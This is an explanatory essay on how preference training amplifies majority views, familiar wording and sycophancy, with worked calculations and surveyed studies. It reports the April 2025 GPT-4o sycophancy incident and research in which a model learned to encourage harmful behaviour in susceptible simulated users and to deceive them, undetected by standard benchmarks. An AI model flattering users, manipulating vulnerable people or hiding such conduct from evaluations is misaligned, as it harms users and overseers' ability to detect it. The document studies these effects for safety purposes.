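Raters' votes show which answer they prefer but not how strongly they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the assistant mention the grant less, which slightly improves the advice for most users but badly harms the students who need the grant.

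Suppose 80% of users value an answer about the grant at 0.5 and another answer at 0.6, while the other 20% value them at 1 and 0 respectively. The grant answer has the higher average value, 0.60 against 0.48. But if everyone always picks the answer they value more, the grant answer loses 80-20.

Some inconsistency among raters helps. People who barely care about a choice may pick almost at random, so their votes partly cancel out, while people who care a great deal vote reliably. If c measures how consistently raters choose the answer that is better for them, they choose it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−c × difference in value)). At c = 5, the wealthy majority votes against the grant answer only 62% of the time, and the overall vote is almost exactly tied.

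Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, analysed how much value such voting can lose. Their measure, distortion, is the average value of the best achievable policy divided by the average value of the one that training produces, in the worst case. When each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(c / 2) × (1 + e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c))

which is about 2.5 at c = 5. For highly consistent raters, standard preference training without a penalty has a worst case at least about twice this minimum. With the usual penalty, the worst case can grow exponentially with c.

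*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that raters compared and the answers that the starting model tends to give. They analysed a version of the method that caps the rewards. If raters compare answers drawn from the starting model itself, this version's worst case is within a constant factor of the best possible. They conclude that the loss is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Nika Haghtalab worked on both the reply and the original paper.

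Both papers measure how satisfied people are, and a comforting falsehood can satisfy them. A method with a perfect distortion of 1 could still teach the model that Philadelphia is the capital if its users most liked to read that.

### Familiar and confident wording

Raters can also favour popular answers because they like familiar text, rather than because they share the beliefs in it. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this typicality bias. It is a form of content bias.

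Researchers tested whether people rate more typical text as more helpful, using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and helpfulness. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The researchers measured how typical each answer was by the probability a base model gave it. More typical answers got higher helpfulness ratings, with a fitted weight of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another.

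If α is that weight, raters add α times the logarithm of an answer's starting probability to its reward. Training then raises the starting probabilities to the power 1 + αβ, even among equally good answers. With α = 0.5 and β = 4, the exponent is 3, and an answer that starts at 60% against its rival ends at 77%. If most raters also believe that answer, their belief adds to the effect. If the model starts by mirroring the raters, the exponent becomes 1 + β + αβ, or 7, and the answer rises from 60% to 94%.

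The fitted weights from *Verbalized Sampling* can't be used in this formula without adjustment, because the paper measures typicality as an average per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The paper establishes the existence and direction of the bias, but the size of its effect on a long answer remains uncertain. People also rated correctness, so familiarity may have influenced those ratings too.

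How confident an answer sounds influences whether raters judge it correct. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. They also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed more of the factual errors in assertive answers. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, even though the cautious answers had fewer, partly because they were shorter.

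Across all answers, ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness raises quality ratings, since good answers may simply sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on a large amount of preference data, was more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. They call this evidence preliminary because the comparison included only one such model. Confident wording helps a popular mistake only if the model states the mistake more confidently than the truth, which is a real possibility when the training text repeats the mistake without qualification.

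A slight preference among raters can't explain every habit of a trained model. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared scientific abstracts written by the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.2. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 occurrences per million words, a 29-fold increase. They also showed people pairs of abstracts, one with many of the words that the trained model favours and one with few. In the 4,039 ratings left after exclusions, raters preferred the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

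Juzek and Ward read this as evidence that human feedback causes the overuse. But a 52.4% preference gives a reward gap of only 0.096. By a rough calculation, turning that gap into a 29-fold increase in odds requires a β of about 35, whereas Xiao and colleagues trained with values from 1 to 10. Each pair also differed in many words, so the preference for any single word was presumably even smaller. The trained version had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, which probably caused some of the increase.

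### Whose opinions come out

Researchers have looked for this amplification in models' answers to opinion polls. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study, compared models' answers with those of Americans surveyed by the Pew Research Center. Xiao and colleagues cite it for the finding that models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion. For a view that 60% of people hold, reaching 99% takes an exponent of about 11, or a β of roughly 10 if the model's answers initially matched the public's. Training could have amplified the majority view that strongly, but the raters may also have been more united than the public or have held different views from it.

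Reward models learn more directly from raters than the language models trained with them do. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open reward models by having each score every possible answer to survey questions, then converting the scores into a distribution of opinion. On an alignment scale where 1 means a perfect match, the best model scored 0.930 and the worst 0.732 against the pooled respondents to one survey. How well a model matched people in general depended mostly on which model it was.

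The ranking of groups by how closely the models resembled them was more consistent from model to model. On the Pew questions, which cover 60 demographic groups, the average correlation between models' rankings was 0.67. People from the American South and people with less formal education ranked high, while some religious groups and people at the political extremes ranked low. Adding a description of a group to the prompt did not reliably shift the rewards towards that group's views.

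These rankings may partly reflect the method. A reward model that gives every option a similar score will look most like groups whose members are evenly divided. Elle also compared the reward models with survey respondents, not with the people whose ratings trained them. The study shows that reward models match some groups better than others, but it can't show whether training strengthened or weakened the majority view among raters.

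### How alike models have become

Another way to look for amplification is to ask questions that have many good answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 such requests for one-word answers, eight times each. "Oak" accounted for 95% of the responses when the request was for a tree, and "serendipity" for 46% when it was for any word at all. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer accounted for at least 80% of the responses.

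People's answers vary much more. For 20 of the categories, Parikh had data on the first example American undergraduates thought of in about 2004. The top answer made up 69% of the models' responses on average and 36% of the students', and the models' responses were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. Only 31% of the students said "oak". The models also rarely gave some common second choices. For example, 14% of students named "orange" as a fruit, compared with 3 of the models' 828 answers. An exponent above 1 would have this effect, increasing the top answer's share and reducing the share of every other answer.

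But the models' top answer often isn't the one that people would choose. When Parikh gave each model one vote, models and students had the same top answer in only five of the 14 categories with complete human data. Two thirds of the students named the United States as a country, and the models almost never did. The models also don't simply repeat the most common word. If they had picked among their own answers in proportion to how often each word appears in written English, the top answer would have averaged 12% of responses instead of 63%. The Census is therefore strong evidence that models resemble one another, but much weaker evidence that they follow a human majority. It also provides little evidence about false beliefs, because answers such as "oak" for a tree are correct.

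Some researchers think that even the resemblance among models' answers has been overstated. In Parikh's account, the dispute starts with "Artificial Hivemind", a 2025 paper by Liwei Jiang and colleagues. The paper used 26,000 open-ended requests and found that models repeat themselves and one another, and that reward models prefer the most common outputs. It counted two answers as alike if their score on a numerical measure of similarity passed a threshold. In 2026, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined this evidence and found that 20 to 32% of pairs of genuinely different answers also passed. They still found some excess similarity with a stricter test. The Census avoids the problem by counting only identical words, but it covers only one-word answers.

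The other question in the dispute is whether raters have much to do with it. Parikh also tested open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. In the largest, OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the 105 models' favourite went as follows:

| Stage | Share matching the favourite |
|---|---|
| Base model | 23% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 54% |
| After preference training (DPO) | 58% |
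| After reinforcement learning | 57% |

Most of the change came before preference training began. In a smaller model, Tülu 3 8B, preference training slightly reduced the favourites' share of answers, from 22% to 19%. OLMo's use of "serendipity" followed a different pattern. The base model never produced the word in 199 valid answers, fine-tuning raised its share to 14%, and the later stages cut it to 7% and then 2%.

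Part of the jump at fine-tuning is just the model learning to answer the question, so Parikh also looked at the probabilities base models gave to about six leading answers in each category. These models already ranked the favourite first in 56 to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. According to Parikh, two other 2026 studies reached similar conclusions. Alexandrine Fortier and colleagues argue that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies a convergence already present in base models. Kunal Samanta and colleagues describe fine-tuning as settling the model on answers it already favoured, after which preference training makes smaller adjustments. Mingyi Liu used a different measure and instead traced the loss of variety within a model to preference training.

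Other choices by developers also affect how conventional a model's answers are. Of 25 models whose step-by-step reasoning Parikh could switch off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. Two versions of DeepSeek's V3 share a base model, but the later one's answers were among the most unusual in the Census, while the earlier one's were fairly ordinary. Constantinos Karouzos and colleagues, whom Parikh also cites, found that the loss of variety depends on the training recipe.

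Preference training can also leave a base model's bias almost unchanged. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) measured which personality traits and jobs a model associates with speakers of African American English and of Standard American English. They then used three methods to train Llama 3 8B on a widely used set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The pattern of associations with dialect barely changed under any method, although associations with explicitly named racial groups shifted more. Supervised fine-tuning before preference training made the associations harder to change.

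In the derivation, if raters' votes don't bear on a bias, the reward gap between the biased and the unbiased answer is about zero, and training leaves their odds about the same at any β. The majority view among raters can affect the model only through comparisons in which they vote on that view, or through other comparisons that the reward model scores similarly.

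## When some users' ratings count for more, and when feedback repeats

Preference training amplifies the majority view among ratings, which may not be the majority view among people. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's users believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, the other 80% know it is Harrisburg, and each person in the 20% rates answers six times as often as each person in the 80%. For every 80 ratings from the larger group, the smaller one supplies 120, so its view gets 60% of the ratings. If the model starts out giving each answer half the time and trains at β = 4, then by the exponent formula it ends up answering Philadelphia about 84% of the time.

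If everyone had rated equally often, the same training would have cut "Philadelphia" to 0.4% of answers. When a group rates m times as often as other people, the odds of its preferred answer are multiplied by m in the ratings and by m^β in the trained model. Here that is 6⁴, or 1,296. A view with 20% support wins most of the ratings only if its holders rate more than four times as often as other people. The effect is smaller if the model starts out answering "Philadelphia" 20% of the time, as the users would, in which case it ends at 56%.

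When a minority of users submits most of the ratings and disagrees with everyone else, training conforms to the majority of ratings but overrules most users. Frequent raters get extra weight, much as successful people do under payoff bias and people of high standing do under prestige bias, but frequent raters may have neither success nor standing.

### Where the extra weight comes from

A group can also gain extra weight because its members are more likely to rate answers at all. If 30% of the Philadelphia believers ever rate an answer and only 5% of the others do, the believers again supply 60% of the ratings, even if nobody rates twice. A limit of one rating per person would bring their share back to 20% in the first example but would not change it in this one. Recruitment can also create an imbalance before anyone compares two answers, for example if a developer hires paid raters from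 a place where 60% of people believe in Philadelphia.

Win-or-loss comparisons don't record how much people care. But where rating is optional, people who feel strongly may be more likely to rate, or may rate more often, so their preferences can still count for more. This sometimes helps. In the earlier example of college advice, the 20% of students who need to hear about the Pell Grant would outvote the indifferent majority if they rated more than four times as often. Strong feelings are a much poorer guide on factual questions.

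Few users leave ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a chat tool for software developers over nine weeks. They clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and in about 2% of conversations. Users of an earlier public chatbot rated more often. According to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), 31% of them rated something, and 19% of conversations contained a rating. These users had agreed to share their data, so they were already a self-selected group.

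The ratio of praise to complaint also varies. On that chatbot, users gave 2.6% of messages a thumbs-up and 2.2% a thumbs-down. *Mining Implicit Relevance Feedback from User Behavior for Web Question Answering* (2020) reports that fewer than one in 100,000 answers in a commercial search engine got explicit feedback, with about 17 negative reactions for each positive one.

Developers can instead look for feedback in what users write. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found it in 454 of 1,000 multi-turn conversations from one public collection and 485 of 1,000 from another. This method captures feedback from far more people than thumbs ratings do, but it overrepresents users who have longer conversations. In the first collection, conversations with feedback averaged 5.5 turns, compared with 2 overall. Part of that gap exists because users can only comment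 on a reply after receiving one.

Much less is known about how people who rate differ from people who don't. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, sampled more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They warn that these differ from ordinary traffic and may over-represent problem cases. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions had above-average thumbs-up rates. Thumbs still carry some information about quality. Paid crowdworkers who reviewed the earlier chatbot's messages judged the liked ones good more often than the others. But none of these figures measure what silent users believe, which a developer would also need to know to apply the 20% calculation to a real product. A few persistent raters can also shift a model when so few people rate.

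### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

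OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May, it gave a more detailed account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this, together with other changes, weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift.

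A signal that is useful at a low weight can be harmful at a higher one. Neither account gives the weights, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs data score the flattering answer two points higher. If the thumbs data have 10% of the weight, the candid answer leads by 0.7 points, and at β = 4 a model that starts evenly split between the two answers ends up giving the candid one 94% of the time. If the thumbs data have 40%, the candid answer trails by 0.2 points and its share drops to 31%.

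OpenAI's offline tests of the model's behaviour generally had good results, and none of its deployment tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, giving more weight to A/B tests in which the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Those tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates. A model trained to earn approval should do well on a test that measures approval, so the good result was weak evidence that the training had worked as intended.

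Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good, and take hands-on testing more seriously. It also planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for users who want to give direct feedback, though these volunteers are self-selected too. In its first account, OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily and to offer several default personalities, since a single default can't suit 500 million weekly users.

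The effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is hard to isolate in this incident because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment. The accounts also don't show whether a vocal minority supplied most of the clicks. The habit that spread was agreeing with whoever was talking, so users with opposite opinions could all have been told they were right.

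### When a model can tell its users apart

A small group can also change a model's behaviour without supplying most of the ratings, if the model can recognise the group's members. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models to play the users and score replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on both, and repeated the process with the updated model.

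In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling, drinking or theft. Only susceptible users gave high scores to replies that encouraged the behaviour. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage the behaviour in those users while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The ratings of the 98% couldn't override those of the 2% because training rewards each answer in its own context. If the model couldn't tell users apart, it would need one policy for everyone, and encouraging harmful behaviour would increase its average reward only if each susceptible user's extra approval was more than 49 times as large as each other user's disapproval. When the model can tell from the conversation which kind of user it is talking to, the majority's ratings no longer affect how it treats the minority.

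The model identified the 2% from background notes that described them as gullible or dependent. In follow-up experiments, half the users were susceptible and the researchers changed the cue that distinguished them. When the only cue was whether users liked red or blue, the model learned the harmful behaviour even faster. When both kinds of user began with identical messages, the model had to distinguish them from the rest of the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

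Standard tests mostly missed this. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on two sycophancy benchmarks and one for toxic language, none of which contained the cues that set off the behaviour. Mixing in safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model flagged as harmful often helped, but it backfired in a ticket-booking task, where the model learned to talk users out of booking instead of lying that a failed booking had succeeded.

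The users were simulated, and they probably rewarded bad advice more reliably than real people would. Williams and colleagues argue that at least a small minority of real users could plausibly give such feedback. They also point out that paid raters are harder to exploit this way, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer. It can learn what pleases raters on average, including their shared mistakes, but not the weaknesses of one rater.

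### When users learn from the model they rate

So far we have assumed that users' beliefs stay fixed while the model changes. If users also learn from the model, its answers affect the ratings it is later trained on.

Suppose 60% of users hold a view and everyone rates equally often. In each round, a developer trains an evenly split model at β = 4, and a random tenth of users then adopt whatever answer the model gives them. In the first round, the model gives the majority's answer 84% of the time, but this raises the view's share among users only to 62%. The share reaches 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. The slope at an even split for one round is 1 + 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 1.3, so users as a group behave like mild conformists even though none of them checks how many others hold the view.

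The feedback loop runs faster when some users rate more often than others. If the 20% who believe the capital is Philadelphia rate six times as often as other users, and their converts do the same, 51% of users hold that belief after five rounds. These calculations leave out everything that might correct an error, such as a user looking up the capital.

Iterated learning, a framework from the study of language evolution, describes a related loop in which each learner learns from the previous learner's output. Ren, Guo and colleagues apply it to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. Each model in a chain starts with the same prior, an initial leaning towards some hypotheses over others. It learns from the previous model's examples, may test its conclusions on a task, then picks the most probable hypothesis and writes examples for the next model.

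Suppose the learners' prior favours hypothesis A over B by 60 to 40, and a single example matches the hypothesis behind it only 55% of the time. Even after an example that points to B, A is about 55% likely, so a learner that picks the likelier hypothesis always picks A, which turns a 60% leaning into 100%. If each learner instead chose a hypothesis in proportion to its probability, the chain would settle at choosing A 60% of the time, much as proportional copying preserves a majority. In both cases, the outcome reflects the learners' prior, whatever the first teacher believed.

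In their first experiment, models inferred which of five objects turned on a light. The researchers named one object "screen" and added an irrelevant instruction to turn off the screen afterwards. This made rules in which the screen was "off" more probable from the start, and the bias usually grew over the generations. Checking each rule against the original examples improved accuracy. With an older GPT-3.5, the final rule explained an average of 7.7 of the eight examples with an external check and 4.8 without one. But with the check, the share of chains that ended with "screen: off" rose from 70% to 80%, because the examples didn't contradict it. Checking removes only the errors that the checker can detect, and raters who hold the mistaken belief about Philadelphia can't detect that error.

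A second experiment involved a bias towards familiar words. Models repeatedly made up acronyms, using those from the previous round as examples. When four of the 20 starting acronyms were common words, about 94% were common words by the end. When the researchers kept only uncommon ones as examples for the next round, 25% were common words by the end.

Ren and colleagues also ran repeated preference training on Llama 2 7B, with another language model choosing the more helpful answers. The answers kept getting longer. Telling the judging model to prefer concise answers slowed the growth without much loss of helpfulness, but too strong a preference for brevity made the answers less helpful. Since no person judged the answers, this experiment can't show how human approval would change over the same rounds.

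Other work has trained models on generated text without using human approval as a signal. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) retrained models on 50,000 passages per generation and attributed the changes partly to a bias towards frequent text, which comes from next-word prediction. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang (2025) found that GPT-2 became progressively more right-leaning. The drift continued even when countermeasures limited model collapse, the general loss of quality that can follow from training on a model's own output.

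### The lock-in hypothesis

These chains contain no users who change their minds. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that people and language models will reinforce each other's beliefs until a population settles on a false belief that new evidence can hardly change.

In one mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI estimate an unknown number from repeated noisy measurements. The AI pools people's current estimates, giving each a trust of λ₁, and people give the pooled estimate a trust of λ₂. People treat the pooled estimate as independent evidence although it already contains their own estimates, so they count the same evidence twice.

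Each pass through this loop multiplies confidence in old estimates by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is below 1, new measurements eventually dominate and everyone converges on the truth. If it is above 1, confidence in old estimates grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so the new evidence never corrects early errors. With 100 people, a trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to push the product above 1. At a product of 1.1, all 15 simulated runs settled on a wrong value.

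"Wrong" here can mean only slightly off. Early measurements in the model are unbiased, so 100 people who pooled them would usually lock in a number close to the truth. The model doesn't include the more worrying case of a widely shared early mistake that later evidence would have corrected. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that people's trust in a group grows more slowly than its size, and that fact-checking and other independent sources work against lock-in.

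They then simulated the loop in words, using a hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano. The copies held opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum and consulted an "authority", another copy that summarised the group's own opinions. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. The authority appeared to be an expert, but all its information came from the group, so trust in it was prestige bias with no extra knowledge to justify it. But every participant was the same model, acting on instructions about how much to trust, and that model's prior could have produced some of the convergence.

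The researchers looked for evidence from people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured the diversity of concepts in users' messages, mainly those about morality, politics or religion. This diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three version changes they could test. When they followed heavy users individually, all six versions of the analysis pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two were statistically significant.

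This is thin evidence for lock-in. Users may write about a narrower range of concepts without changing their beliefs, and the data don't show whether any belief was false. The researchers say they aren't certain why diversity dropped and call for randomised trials. They also cite laboratory work by Glickman and Sharot in which interacting with AI amplified people's biases, but they consider tasks such as sorting images into two categories unrepresentative of ordinary use.

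A 2026 experiment did put people and models in the same groups. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, formed groups of 24 in which random pairs described the same abstract shape for 40 rounds. Participants earned more when their description resembled their partner's. They knew that some partners might be AI agents but not how many. The researchers measured consensus as the average similarity of the final descriptions:

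| AI agents | People | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.73 |

In the group with three agents, the agents mostly adapted to the people, and consensus rose. In groups with eight or more agents, people moved further towards the agents' original wording than the agents moved towards the people's. The agents had more influence because they began with similar descriptions and changed them less. When 18 of the 24 participants were agents, the group agreed on words such as "triangle" and "square", whereas the group with three agents used words such as "rabbit" and "sit". People in the agent-dominated group also agreed less with the final description, even though they had helped to produce it.

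Judging by the participant numbers, each condition had one group, so differences between single groups may account for part of the pattern. The dip with eight agents is somewhat better supported, since two more groups whose agents had different instructions also reached low consensus. The dip disappeared with a smaller model, whose wording was less stable.

Participants said they were more willing to adopt descriptions close to the group's average, which Chen and colleagues call conformity pressure. But the analysis didn't test for conformist bias in the strict sense, and participants had a financial reason to match the group. The experiment also covers only the half of the feedback loop in which people learn from models, because nobody retrained the agents on what the participants wrote or liked.

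## Why approval training rewards agreeing with the user

The sycophancy that GPT-4o showed in April 2025 differs from conformist bias, though the two can look alike because in both a learner goes along with other people. A conformist responds to how many people hold a view, whereas a sycophantic model responds to what one person thinks, even if nobody else thinks it. If one user writes that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and another writes that it's Harrisburg, a sycophantic model tells each of them that they are right, while a model that follows the majority gives both of them the same answer.

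The slope at an even split, s, makes the difference precise. Suppose a share p of users believes in Philadelphia and every user states their belief. The model agrees with probability a and otherwise gives the other answer. Over all conversations,

share of "Philadelphia" answers = a p + (1 − a)(1 − p)

The slope of this line is 2a − 1. A model that always agrees has a slope of 1, so its answers match the users' split exactly. A model that agrees 80% of the time has a slope of 0.6 and gives the answer held by 60% of users only 56% of the time. If the model agrees more readily with one view than with the other, the slope is the sum of the two agreement rates minus 1, which can't exceed 1. The model's answer to any single user doesn't depend on what everybody else believes. Sycophancy alone therefore can't make a model conformist near an even split.

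Sycophancy also does a different kind of harm from amplifying the majority view among raters. When the majority is wrong, a model that amplifies its view repeats the mistake to every user, including those who knew better. A sycophantic model fails to correct users who are already mistaken, but it doesn't mislead those who are right.

Payoff bias, with approval as the payoff, fits sycophancy better than prestige bias does. If payoff bias is the cause, experimenters should find that training increases agreement on prompts where agreeing earns a higher reward than correcting the user, and reduces it where correcting earns more. Prestige bias might apply if a model treats the user as an authority, but models and reward models also favour users who say they are unsure of their answer, which does not suggest high standing.

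Payoff bias describes the training better than it describes the finished model. Nobody rewards the model in an ordinary conversation, and it agrees because training rewarded agreement. Majorities still matter during training, but the relevant majority is the raters who prefer agreeable answers, regardless of what they believe about Pennsylvania.

### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies something false. Each possible answer gets A = 1 if it endorses the user's claim and A = 0 if it corrects it. Training multiplies an answer's starting probability by exp(βr) and rescales, so for any one prompt

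change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr)

with both quantities taken over the starting model's answers. The covariance is positive when agreeing answers tend to get larger multipliers than correcting ones, and only then does agreement increase. The proof is short. The trained rate of agreement is the average of A × e^(βr) divided by the average of e^(βr), and subtracting the starting rate leaves the covariance term. The result holds exactly at any optimisation pressure, provided that training reaches its best possible solution.

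Because each answer either agrees or corrects, the same result can be written as

trained agreement = p₁m₁ / (p₁m₁ + p₀m₀)

where p₁ and p₀ are the starting probabilities of agreeing and correcting, and m₁ and m₀ are the average multipliers in the two groups.

Suppose a model initially agrees with the user's mistake 30% of the time, every agreeing answer scores 0.5 points more than every correcting one, and β = 2. Then m₁ is e^(2 × 0.5) times m₀, or about 2.72 times as large. The odds of agreement rise from 0.43 to 1.16, which raises the rate to about 54%. A reward gap of 0.5 corresponds to raters preferring the agreeing answer 62% of the time, so a fairly mild preference is enough to turn a model that usually corrects this mistake into one that endorses it slightly more than half the time.

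The increase depends heavily on how sure the model was to begin with. With the same reward gap of 0.5:

| Starting agreement | After training at β = 2 | After training at β = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 36% |
| 10% | 23% | 86% |
| 30% | 54% | 96% |
| 50% | 73% | 98% |
| 90% | 96% | almost 100% |

The change in agreement is proportional to p₁ × p₀ × (m₁ − m₀), divided by the average multiplier. The product p₁ × p₀ is largest when the model is evenly split and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same answer. Confidence therefore protects a model, but only if the training pressure is modest. At β = 2, a model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time gains less than two points, which fits Shapira and colleagues' conclusion that a confident model is effectively immune. At β = 8, the same model ends up agreeing more than a third of the time. Unsure models are the most exposed. A model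 is likely to be unsure where its training text is divided, and users may well be mistaken about the same topics.

### What raters have to prefer

When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change in agreement is roughly

β × p₁ × p₀ × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

The difference in brackets is the mean reward gap. In the example, the approximation gives an increase of 21 points instead of the true 24. Under light training, the sign of the mean reward gap determines whether sycophancy rises or falls.

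Under heavier training, a few exceptional answers can make the model agree less, even when agreement scores higher on average. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually tactful, score 4. Agreement then scores 0.8 points higher on average. At β = 0.5, a model that starts at 30% agreement rises to 35%. At β = 2, it falls to 2%, because the multiplier for the tactful corrections has become very large. Similarly, if a few flattering answers score far above everything else, heavier training can increase agreement even when corrections score higher on average.

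The next step is to trace the reward gap back to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one bear directly on it, so Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer in each such mixed pair and average them:

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

where P is the probability that the agreeing answer wins. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters' preferences exactly, this mixed-pair bias statistic equals the mean reward gap. If the model fits imperfectly, a positive B still guarantees a positive gap as long as B is large enough compared with the fitting error. For example, if every probability lies between 10% and 90% and the average error on mixed pairs is two percentage points, B has to exceed about 0.22, which corresponds to raters choosing agreement 56% of the time.

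The average log-odds can favour correction even when raters choose agreement more often. Suppose that, of every ten agreeing answers, nine each beat the correction 60% of the time and one is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds, B, is about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction. Raters who are lenient about small mistakes can therefore still train a model to correct users if they firmly reject the worst flattery.

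Each prompt has its own B, which can be positive for two prompts that take opposite sides of the same question. So even if a developer balanced the training data evenly between users who believe the answer is Philadelphia and users who believe it is Harrisburg, the reward model could still learn to reward agreement.

Raters can produce a positive B for two reasons. They may like answers that support the user and spare them embarrassment, even when they know the user is wrong. Or they may share the user's mistake and prefer the answer they think is true. Because of this second possibility, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts train more sycophantic models. A rater who thinks the answer is Philadelphia rewards agreement with a user who says "Philadelphia" but would penalise agreement with one who says "Harrisburg", while a rater who likes support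 rewards both. Researchers therefore need to test a model with users who hold each view before they call its agreement sycophancy.

### Whether rewards favour agreement in practice

Shapira and colleagues then measured the reward gap in three open reward models, which had about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters and were trained on human comparisons. They took prompts from tests of factual knowledge and added pressure from the user. In some, the user suggested a wrong answer but said "but I'm really not sure". In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure.

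For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. They then compared the average scores that three reward models gave each set. The answers meant to support the user scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer. The proportion was similar across the three reward models, so the larger ones were no better.

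On the remaining 60 to 70% of prompts, the correction received the higher reward. Whether training makes a model more sycophantic overall therefore depends on how many prompts reward agreement rather than correction, how large the reward gaps are, and how unsure the model is about each question.

To test whether the gap predicts behaviour, the researchers used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. Nothing about the model itself changes, but a larger N applies more pressure. The theory carries over, with

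change in agreement = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than the given one. They sorted the prompts by the sign of the reward gap, which they had measured on answers from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

Payoff bias predicts this agreement with the user. Conformist bias doesn't, because the prompts contain only the user's opinion and no information about how common it is.

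The 30 to 40% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. The instruction to support the user probably also made the answers warmer and less hedged, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment, so some of the gap may come from a preference for an encouraging style. The figure may also differ for the reward models companies use, which are often much larger and trained on unpublished data.

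### What people reward

The evidence that raters like agreement goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024). According to Shapira and colleagues, it found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

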